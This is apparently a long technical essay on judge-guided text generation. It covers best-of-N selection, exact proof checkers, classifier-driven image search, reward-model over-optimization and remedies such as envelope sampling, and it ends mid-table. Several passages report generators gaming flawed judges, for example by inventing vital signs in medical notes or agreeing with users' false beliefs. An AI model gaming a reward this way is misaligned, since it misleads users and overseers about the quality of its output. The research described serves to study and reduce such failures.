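Drawing more drafts doesn't fix this. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that chooses at random among the accepted drafts. If the judge accepts good drafts at rate $\tau$ and bad ones at rate $f$, the chance of ending up with a good draft is

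$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches $\tau p/s$, shown in the last column of the table. After that, extra drafts add good and bad acceptances in the same ratio as before. Llama 3 8B's attempts on MATH eventually included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

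The trade between judge and generator is easiest to see in odds:

$$\text{odds of good after acceptance} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{f}$$

The judge in the table multiplies the odds by 1,000. Getting from one good draft in a million to even odds takes another factor of 1,000, which can come from either a better generator or a stricter judge. A second judge of the same quality would supply it if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but judges' mistakes are often related. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

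Even the worst row of the table may be useful to a publisher, though. An editor who would have had to read a million drafts now has to read a thousand, and one of them is probably very good. The trouble comes when the system has no editor and publishes whatever the judge accepts. (Most systems keep the top-scoring draft instead of a random accepted one. That can do better or worse, depending on the judge's errors among its highest scores.)

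### Chess and the half-finished draft

In chess, a program that judges moves accurately can play well because generating the options is trivial. A position usually has a few dozen legal moves, and a program can list them all. The list always includes the best move, so the program only has to score each move and play the one with the highest score. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer to predict the winning chances that the chess engine Stockfish would assign to each move. Their program played the move with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead, and reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people.

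A language model also chooses from a list, since it gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, but these choices are hard to score. A judge trained on finished stories can't be used to choose between "the" and "a" as the next word, and judging only finished drafts can require writing a huge number of them. If a generator writes each page of a 300-page novel well with probability 0.95, independently of the other pages, the chance that all 300 are good is $0.95^{300}$, or about one in five million. If a judge instead checks each page as it is written and has the bad ones rewritten, the generator needs to write only about 316 pages on average to complete a good book.

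Rohatgi and colleagues work out what a judge of unfinished drafts should estimate. Let $y_{1:h}$ be the first $h$ steps of a response that will have $H$ steps. The ideal judge gives the expected value of the finished product if the original model carries on from there:

$$V(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau(x, y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\right]$$

A system that multiplies each next step's probability by this value samples exactly from the target distribution, and can be exponentially faster than one that judges only complete drafts. But calculating the true value is usually intractable, so in practice the judge learns a slightly inaccurate estimate from examples.

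In one of their examples, the judge is accurate but one step late, so its score for a draft doesn't reflect the latest step. It gives every possible next step the same score, so a system that only moves forward writes exactly as it would have without a judge. Many faults in novels take at least this long to show. For example, a chapter that gives away the murderer may read well until the next chapter depends on the suspense.

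Small errors can also add up over a long draft. If a judge slightly overrates one kind of step, each choice is only a little off, but after enough steps the distribution of finished works differs noticeably from the target. Matching the target distribution is a strict standard, because a reader might not mind the difference. Rohatgi and colleagues address both problems by letting the system go back. Their method, VGB, sometimes erases its latest steps and tries again, with probabilities chosen so that a wide class of errors does not build up with length. A judge that detects a mistake only after the step is taken becomes useful again, because the system can undo that step.

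Evaluations of chess positions are also easier to check than judgments of fiction, because the rules determine who won. A programmer can always test a program's evaluation of a position by having strong players finish the game. Testing a judgment of a first chapter in this way would require writing the rest of the book and finding readers for it.

### Proofs with an exact checker

In mathematics, a searcher can have a judge that never accepts a bad candidate, apart from bugs. Mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean, where a small core program checks every step. The false acceptance rate $f$ is then effectively zero, so the base-rate problem disappears, and a candidate that passes is a valid proof however many others failed before it.

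In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.

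Aaronson's 2016 chapter makes the Riemann proof even more striking. He illustrated a world where P = NP with a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis of up to a billion lines, which presumably nobody would try otherwise but which one could seriously contemplate in that world. Ten years later the proof exists, at under 2% of that length, and finding it didn't require showing that P = NP. Versions of Lean that could check proofs had been available for years, but the search could reach the end only once generators gave correct steps enough probability.

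The search also took sustained human effort. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided the models over months of repeated work, whereas most of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. An expert who chooses what to try next adds to the generator's factor.

An exact checker verifies a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so if a theorem is badly translated, any proof the search finds will be of the wrong statement. The day after Alpöge's release, members of the Lean community certified that the code proves the Riemann Hypothesis as formalized in Lean's mathematical library. According to Torres, they also checked whether that formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code relies on a bug in Lean's core.

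The checker also doesn't test whether a proof is good in the sense mathematicians care about. Alpöge released no readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres quotes Aaronson, who says mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expects that distilling the ideas will take years. So even in claim (b)'s greatest success, the search delivered correctness, and people will have to judge which of the ideas are illuminating.

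In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". That seems reasonable, but most of what readers value in a story can't be definitely tested.

### Pictures from a classifier

Boaz proposed searching with the judge's factor alone. The writer Gwern made a similar proposal in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, after trying to train a music generator against a judge fitted to about 7,400 ratings. The trained generator's tunes won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Gwern suspected that there were too few ratings and found the judge easy to fool, but also proposed dropping the generator and using gradient ascent to adjust each piece directly to raise the judge's score.

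Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had already tried this kind of search on images in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They looked for pictures that would get the highest possible scores from an image classifier, a judge that estimates how likely a picture is to show, say, a starfish. The classifier had been trained on over a million photographs. Their main method imitated evolution. For each category, the program kept the best-scoring picture so far, made random changes to it, and replaced it whenever a changed version scored higher.

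The resulting pictures got very high scores, but people mostly couldn't recognise them. The winning "school bus" was a pattern of yellow and black stripes. Few other things in photographs look like that, so the stripes are excellent evidence of a school bus, and a classifier that only had to sort photographs didn't need to learn that a bus also has wheels and windows.

Nguyen and colleagues connect the failure to the missing factor. Their classifier estimated the probability of a label given a picture, but the search didn't account for how probable the picture itself was. A model of both could have rejected the stripes as an unlikely photograph. The choice of generator also mattered in their experiments. Pictures made by changing pixels one by one looked like television static, whereas those made by changing the settings of a small network that draws regular shapes were bold, symmetrical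 patterns. The team entered some of these patterns in a juried student art exhibition, which accepted them and gave them an award. The classifier contributed little to that success, since it had labeled the patterns as everyday objects.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) got much better pictures by changing the judge. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, they used a classifier that had gone through adversarial training. For each training photograph $x$ with label $y$, the program first looks for the small change $\delta$ that most damages the classifier's answer, and then adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to get the changed photograph right:

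$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $L_\theta$ measures the classifier's error and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Such a classifier can't rely on clues that a barely visible change can erase, so it has to use features that people can also see. A search therefore has to put something dog-like into the picture to raise its score for "dog". Santurkar and colleagues started from noise with roughly the colours and layout of the category's photographs, followed the gradient of the score, and produced images of recognisable animals and objects.

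This is the best evidence that a judge can guide a search with hardly any generator behind it. The starting noise supplied a little of the missing factor, but the classifier determined most of the result. The search produced recognisable pictures, but a recognisable picture of a dog can still be a poor one, and nobody had trained the classifier to tell good pictures from poor ones.

### Which of these conditions writing meets

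Language models probably write good short pieces often enough for a search to find one. In the imitation study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts chose unmodified GPT-4o's passage over the human one 19% of the time. If that means roughly one passage in five is good by an expert's standard, a search needs about five drafts on average to find a good one. This estimate is crude, because some of the 19% must come from experts disagreeing about the same passage.

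The judge's accuracy then limits the search. If 20% of passages are good, a judge that passes 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones multiplies the odds that a passage is good by only 1.5, which raises the share of good passages to 27%. To reach 80%, the judge would have to multiply the odds by 16, for example by passing 80% of the good passages and 5% of the bad. None of the judges of fiction described so far has shown accuracy close to that on machine-written drafts.

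Both factors are a problem when searching for a masterpiece. If a generator writes one great story per million drafts, an accepted draft has even odds of being great only if the judge wrongly accepts no more than about one draft in a million. To be 95% confident that the judge's error rate is that low, testers would have to see it correctly reject about three million drafts in a row. LitBench's test set, by comparison, has 2,480 pairs.

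A program can check some parts of a writer's task exactly, such as whether a story stays within a 50-word limit or a novel never uses the letter "e". These checks are worth running because they take almost no compute and raise the share of good drafts by removing failures, but a story can pass all of them and still be dull.

Adversarial training looks more promising, though it's harder to apply to prose than to photographs because it relies on knowing which changes shouldn't affect the verdict. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after a barely visible change to its pixels, so the training program can make millions of such changes without asking people to judge the results. Some changes to writing are similar. For example, padding a story with empty sentences shouldn't improve its score. But small changes to a text can also matter. Replacing "two seats" with "a ticket" in the caption about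 the giant amoeba on the plane ruins the joke. A judge trained to ignore changes of that size would be harder to fool, but it would also miss much of what makes a line funny.

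## How selection magnifies a judge's errors

A system that keeps the top-scoring draft depends on how accurate the judge is at its highest scores. Few works in a test set score that high, so accuracy on the test set is weak evidence about the drafts the system will pick. Generating more drafts can improve the output or ruin it, depending on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### When more drafts always help

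In the simplest case, the judge's scores and the drafts' true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of $r$. Measure both in standard deviations from the average draft. A draft with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $rs$, however high $s$ is. If $m_N$ is the expected highest score among $N$ drafts, the expected quality of the selected draft is

$$r \, m_N$$

The value of $m_N$ is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With $r = 0.5$, expected quality rises by 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for film scripts, such a judge has a pairwise accuracy of only 67%, but selecting its top-rated draft from 100 raises expected quality to about the 89th percentile of what the generator writes.

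The gains shrink because $m_N$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. The selected draft is also worse than its score suggests, since the best of a hundred drafts has a score of 2.5 but an expected quality of 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain this shortfall by treating the score as quality plus independent noise. Quality and noise then contribute to the selected draft's high score in proportion to their variances. At a correlation of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the quality, so most of that high score is expected to come from noise. In this model, though, extra drafts never lower the expected quality of the one selected.

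With $r = 0.5$, this model predicts that the top-scored of 64 stories would be better than the bottom-scored one about 97% of the time, but Fein and colleagues' readers chose it only 56.4% of the time. Disagreement among readers accounts for some of the difference. The rest suggests that the judge's correlation with quality was far lower on machine-written stories, or that some stories got top scores for reasons other than quality.

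### One bad draft in a hundred

Now suppose that 1% of the drafts contain an artifact, such as a burst of lyrical reflection that the judge has learned to associate with winning stories. Each of these drafts scores +4 but has a true quality of −2. The other 99% are as before. Only about one ordinary draft in 32,000 scores above 4, so an artifact nearly always wins if there is one. The expected quality is then close to

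$$0.99^N \times 0.5\, m_N \;-\; 2\,(1 - 0.99^N)$$

With ten drafts, the chance of having no artifact is 0.904, which gives 0.904 × 0.77 − 0.096 × 2, or about 0.5.

| Drafts | Chance of no artifact | Average score of the selected draft | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.8 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 4.0 | −1.9 |

The quality of the selected draft peaks at nine or ten drafts, but its score keeps rising. From about 45 drafts on, the system does worse than publishing a draft at random. The last figure is −1.9 instead of −2 because an ordinary draft occasionally outscores the artifacts. With about 22,000 drafts, this would happen half the time, and average quality would return to near zero. This recovery depends on every artifact scoring exactly 4. If some scored 6 or 10, it would come much later or never.

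The problem would barely show up on a random test set. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one artifact, and the judge gets nearly all of those wrong, so its pairwise accuracy falls from 66.7% to 65.4%. On a test set the size of LitBench's, accuracy typically varies by about one point by chance. If the test stories are all human-written and only the generator produces the artifact, accuracy doesn't fall at all. Testers who have numerical quality ratings for the drafts would learn more from the correlation between those ratings and the judge's scores, which gives more weight to extreme cases and falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

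Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general rule. Rank a generator's drafts by score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at each rank. Best-of-N then produces an expected quality of

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates on the highest scores as $N$ grows. With 64 drafts, nearly half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to the top-scoring share $\delta$ of drafts therefore does little damage until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$, which is 100 when $\delta$ is 1%. More drafts can lower quality only if $Q$ decreases somewhere.

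To see how often this happens with real judges, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. All six involved writing short programs. One model's selections were most often correct when it chose between two responses, and their correctness had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when it chose among 32. Three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, lowered correctness even when choosing between two responses, and lowered it by 7.6 to 17.1 points when choosing among 32.

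Failures of this kind were rare in these tests, at least up to 32 drafts. Checking ordinary ranking accuracy also identified the risky combinations almost as well as looking directly at the top scores. A judge's average accuracy is therefore useful evidence about selection, though it can mislead, as the artifact example shows. Whether these failures are equally rare in fiction is unknown, because nobody can mark a story right or wrong by running it.

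### Over-optimization curves

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it for language models. They could not afford to buy enough human verdicts, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" judge, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a generator against each small judge and tracked how the gold judge scored its responses.

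They plotted the results against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is about 1.2 for 10 drafts and 1.9 for 100. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

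Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

with heights of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ and $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

The $\alpha d$ term corresponds to the benign case, in which quality rises roughly with $\sqrt{\log N}$. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to outputs unlike anything the judge was trained on, which is where artifacts lower quality. The decline after the peak can be very gradual. If quality under best-of-N peaks at 100 drafts, then by the formula it doesn't fall back to its starting point until about 5 million. Quality falls much faster in the artifact example because all the artifacts there have the same high score.

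Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then accurately predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ and led to higher peak gold scores. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator started out better and gained less, but peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

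One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of using a model to stand in for the public. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten drafts, a small judge picked "A sponge", and from 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold judge rated much lower. From 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, the sponge. The curves measure how far a small model's ratings depart from a large model's, so they don't show the large model's own mistakes.

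These were models of the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* covered generators trained or filtered with a separate judge, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

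Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, trained smaller judges on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. In their theory, the attainable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the peaks closely, though plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest judge's results almost as well.

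More data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to fix a judge. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Making the models larger may help more. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger judges and larger generators were both associated with higher gold ratings, but the study covers only 16 configurations and explicitly does not claim that the pattern is a universal law.

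### What coverage and average error guarantee

A user of best-of-N would like to know how many drafts are safe, given how accurate the judge is on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove what can be promised in the worst case. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary drafts. Let $C$ be a coverage coefficient like the one used earlier for sharpening, which is large when the generator rarely writes what some better writer would. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of the better writer by at most about

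$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as the number of drafts grows, because the generator has more chances to write something good. The second grows because the judge's errors may be concentrated in a few drafts. If the judge overrates one draft in $N$ by $e$ and is otherwise perfect, its mean squared error is $e^2/N$, so $e$ can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A search through $N$ drafts has about a 63% chance of including at least one such draft.

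If $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which would be an extraordinarily accurate judge, the bound is 0.26 for 100 drafts, falls to its minimum of about 0.22 near 217, and rises to 0.33 for 1,000. For 10,000 drafts it is 1, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, so a better proof couldn't remove that term. These are worst cases, and an actual judge may do much better, but we can't tell that from its average error alone.

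Best-of-N has one setting, the number of drafts, which controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the judge. Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the two. It discards drafts that score below a cut-off and chooses randomly among the rest, with probability proportional to how far each scores above the cut-off. The method has a guarantee that holds for any number of drafts.

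In tests on school mathematics with 8,192 drafts, best-of-N with the weakest judge lowered the generator's accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms, while the new method, with its cut-off tuned, raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest judge, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. The new method's extra caution mattered mainly when the judge was weak, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

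### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors can make selection fail even when they are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens as the required score rises without limit. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, as with film revenues.

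If a judge's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, then as the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the drafts that pass it approaches the average of all drafts. Those drafts score high because of large errors, which carry no information about quality. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the expected quality of the selected drafts keeps rising with the threshold, and it has no ceiling if quality itself has none.

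A KL penalty doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a generator has a one-in-a-million chance of writing something that scores above 1,000, and training raises that chance to one in a thousand. The average score goes up by about one point or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, training could instead raise the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million, with a divergence of only about 0.00001. The generator could therefore reach a high average score with very little divergence, and without writing any better, by writing exactly as before nearly all the time and occasionally producing nonsense that gets an extremely high score.

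Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that resembled a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. The best they found would have raised the average score by only 0.026 points at a divergence of about 13, so a generator penalized for divergence would gain almost nothing from them. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. Finite samples can also miss a heavy tail. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with one mildly heavy-tailed error, quality was still rising at 512 drafts, although their theory implies that it must eventually fall.

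The assumption that errors are independent of quality is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge's errors vary most among bad drafts, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores go to bad drafts that the judge greatly overrated. Gui and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind in which the judge still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise finds that the relationship between errors and quality matters, as well as the weight of the tail. The relationship can also help selection. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), best-of-N can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the extreme scores.

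Heavy tails are a realistic worry for a judge that predicts film revenue in dollars. Taking the logarithm of its scores would protect a generator trained on the average score, but would not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

### Marking down unfamiliar drafts

If a judge goes wrong mainly on drafts unlike the ones it knows, a system can deduct points for unfamiliarity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a second network. They take the judge's internal representation of a response, $T(x,y)$, and train a small predictor $P(x,y)$ to reproduce it on the generator's ordinary responses. The predictor does well on familiar kinds of response and badly on strange ones. The adjusted score subtracts its error:

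$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Yu and colleagues prove that this beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of a response's features. The proof also needs strong conditions on the judge, the generator and the predictor. Their experiments used a small Llama model as the generator and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tried it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The percentages of correct answers were:

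| Test | Judge alone, at its best | Judge alone, 512 drafts | Judge with deduction, 512 drafts | Deduction alone, 512 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On one GSM8K problem, the response the judge ranked first out of 1,000 was a long, orderly solution with the wrong answer. The deduction moved it to 996th. On another problem, the deduction moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first.

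As the last column shows, the system did best on the two harder tests when it ignored the judge's score and picked the most familiar-looking response. That works when familiar responses tend to be correct and properly formatted. In fiction it would probably favour clichés, as sharpening by probability would. An original opening and a string of overwrought similes may both be unfamiliar, and the predictor's error can't be used to tell them apart. Pessimism of this kind should still protect a story-writing system from gibberish.

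### Where to buy human verdicts

People can tell a bold draft from a broken one, so another remedy is to ask them about a few drafts and use their answers to correct the judge. Which drafts they read matters a great deal. In the artifact example, an editor who reads 50 random drafts has only about a 40% chance of seeing an artifact, while an editor who reads the winners of five separate best-of-100 searches has over a 99% chance.

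Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turn this idea into a method called envelope sampling. They assume that training reaches the ideal result for a KL penalty described earlier, which multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its reward. They also assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a certain distance of the current judge. For each output $x$, they take the highest probability that training against any reward $f$ in that range could give it:

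$$\rho^*(x) \;\propto\; \max_f\, \pi_f(x)$$

Here $\pi_f$ is the generator after training against $f$. Labelling outputs drawn from $\rho^*$ minimises the worst-case mismatch between the labelled outputs and those the trained generator might produce. In practice, the method draws outputs from a generator already trained against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to the rarer ones.

One experiment tested envelope sampling on writing notes of medical consultations. The judge rewarded complete notes, including vital signs, so a generator could raise its score by inventing a blood pressure. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes came from the original generator, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The rate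 before any training was 1.6%.

Envelope sampling clearly kept training from lowering quality here, but it raised quality only slightly. The average quality rating was 0.651 before training, 0.658 after training with envelope sampling, and 0.563 after training with the ordinary labels. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the ratings in place of physicians.

In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreement with users who held false beliefs. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the rate was still 33.5%, but the same number of labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%.

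The elaborate weighting may not be essential. When Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled outputs straight from the generator trained against the flawed judge, the clinical results were about as good as with envelope sampling. In simulations, the weighting helped when the judge overrated several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because otherwise the most overrated kind took up nearly all the labels. That could easily happen in fiction, where one cliché may score slightly higher than another and crowd it out of the sample.

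The assumption that the true reward lies near the judge's score is hard to check, and more of a stretch for stories than for vital signs. An expert who reads eight top-scored stories can say that they all end with the same lyrical reflection, but correcting the judge for that may send the generator to a different artifact. Collecting new labels as training proceeds should help with this. If a training run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a freshly trained judge for each, the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gain of

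$$\beta\, d \log k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same at every stage and that the distances add up. With four stages, the extra gain is about $1.4\,\beta d$. The $\alpha$ term is unchanged, so ordinary noise still causes as much loss with the new judges as it did with the first one.

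## Why the more accurate judge can be the worse teacher

Anyone who trains a generator against a judge has to choose the judge before training starts. The figure they are most likely to have is static accuracy, the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of texts that existed before the training. In several recent experiments, the judge with the higher static accuracy did not produce the better generator.

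### Story judges that lost their lead

One of these experiments used the LitBench stories. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares "answer-only" judges, which immediately name the better of two stories, with "thinking" judges, which write out their reasons first. A larger model, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, supplied the training labels for both types of judge. The same model, rather than human readers, also rated the generators' stories.

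The thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size tested, yet the answer-only judges trained the higher-rated generator in seven of eight matched comparisons. With each generator taken at its best, the average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual Elo scale. A copy of one thinking judge saved during training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, also trained a better generator than a later copy with 82.3%.

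The model that rated the stories was an answer-only judge from the same family, so it may have favoured generators trained by similar judges. When a different model compared stories from two of the eight pairs of generators, the answer-only generators' stories won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those pairs, 94% of the answer-only generator's stories opened with the same line. The experiment therefore shows that static accuracy failed to predict the ratings, but it doesn't show that answer-only judges produce better writers.

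Nor was learning from the story pairs useless. It raised the peak rating of an answer-only judge's generator from 476 to 961.

### Scores too close together to teach

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation for failures of this kind. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge ranks drafts, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. In a simple model, the generator has a separate adjustable weight for each possible draft. A small step of training changes the weight of draft $y$ in proportion to

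$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes the draft, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the generator's average score. Suppose a generator can write three drafts, and two judges score them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Draft | Probability | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Competent | 30% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Excellent | 10% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

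Judge A ranks all three pairs correctly, but most of its scale covers texts that this generator never writes, such as gibberish and Chekhov. Judge B ranks only two of the three pairs correctly, because it scores the dull draft above the competent one. One training step of the same size raises the probability of the excellent draft from 10% to 10.03% with judge A and to 11.2% with judge B.

Razin and colleagues measure this difference by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two drafts $y$ and $y'$ from the generator:

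$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

The variance of the scores is about 0.00005 for judge A and 0.08 for judge B. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise quality by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a judge that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one excellent draft far above the rest.

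An obvious remedy is to multiply judge A's scores by 50. Many training programs do something similar automatically by dividing the scores in each group of drafts by their standard deviation. This works if the small differences in score reflect real differences in quality, but if they are mostly noise, it magnifies the noise.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. They trained five judges on different mixtures of responses by the generator and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. This judge was perfectly accurate, but quality rose much more slowly under it than under the less accurate ones. Early in training, one imperfect judge even beat ArmoRM itself. The correlations with the gain in quality after one pass through the training prompts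 were:

| Property of the judge | Correlation with gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the generator's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only six judges, one of them built to be a slow teacher. The other five rank in the same order by accuracy on the generator's own responses as by reward variance, so they can't show which of the two matters. Ranking them by accuracy on the dataset's responses nearly reverses that order. The judge trained only on the dataset scored highest there, at 76.2%, but had the lowest accuracy of the five on the generator's responses, at 58.7%, and the lowest variance. The more practical lesson may be that testers should have measured accuracy on the generator's responses instead of the dataset's.

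The judge's accuracy matters more as training continues, because quality stops rising sooner under an inaccurate judge and may then fall. Accuracy also matters more for best-of-N, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### A different generator needs a different judge

Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the judge. A judge that mainly penalizes bad grammar can teach a clumsy generator a lot, but it will give nearly equal scores to everything a fluent one writes. Razin and colleagues tried four public judges on several generators and found that the best judge depended on the generator. The judge that scored lowest on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every generator, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for quality to rise with them.

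*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of four sizes on science questions. Each judge checked a response against a list of criteria. A small classifier attached to the judge's internal state produced the verdicts, except for one extra judge that wrote its verdicts out. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts and scored the trained generators. The untrained generator scored 0.23.

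| Judge, by parameters | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.79 | 0.56 |
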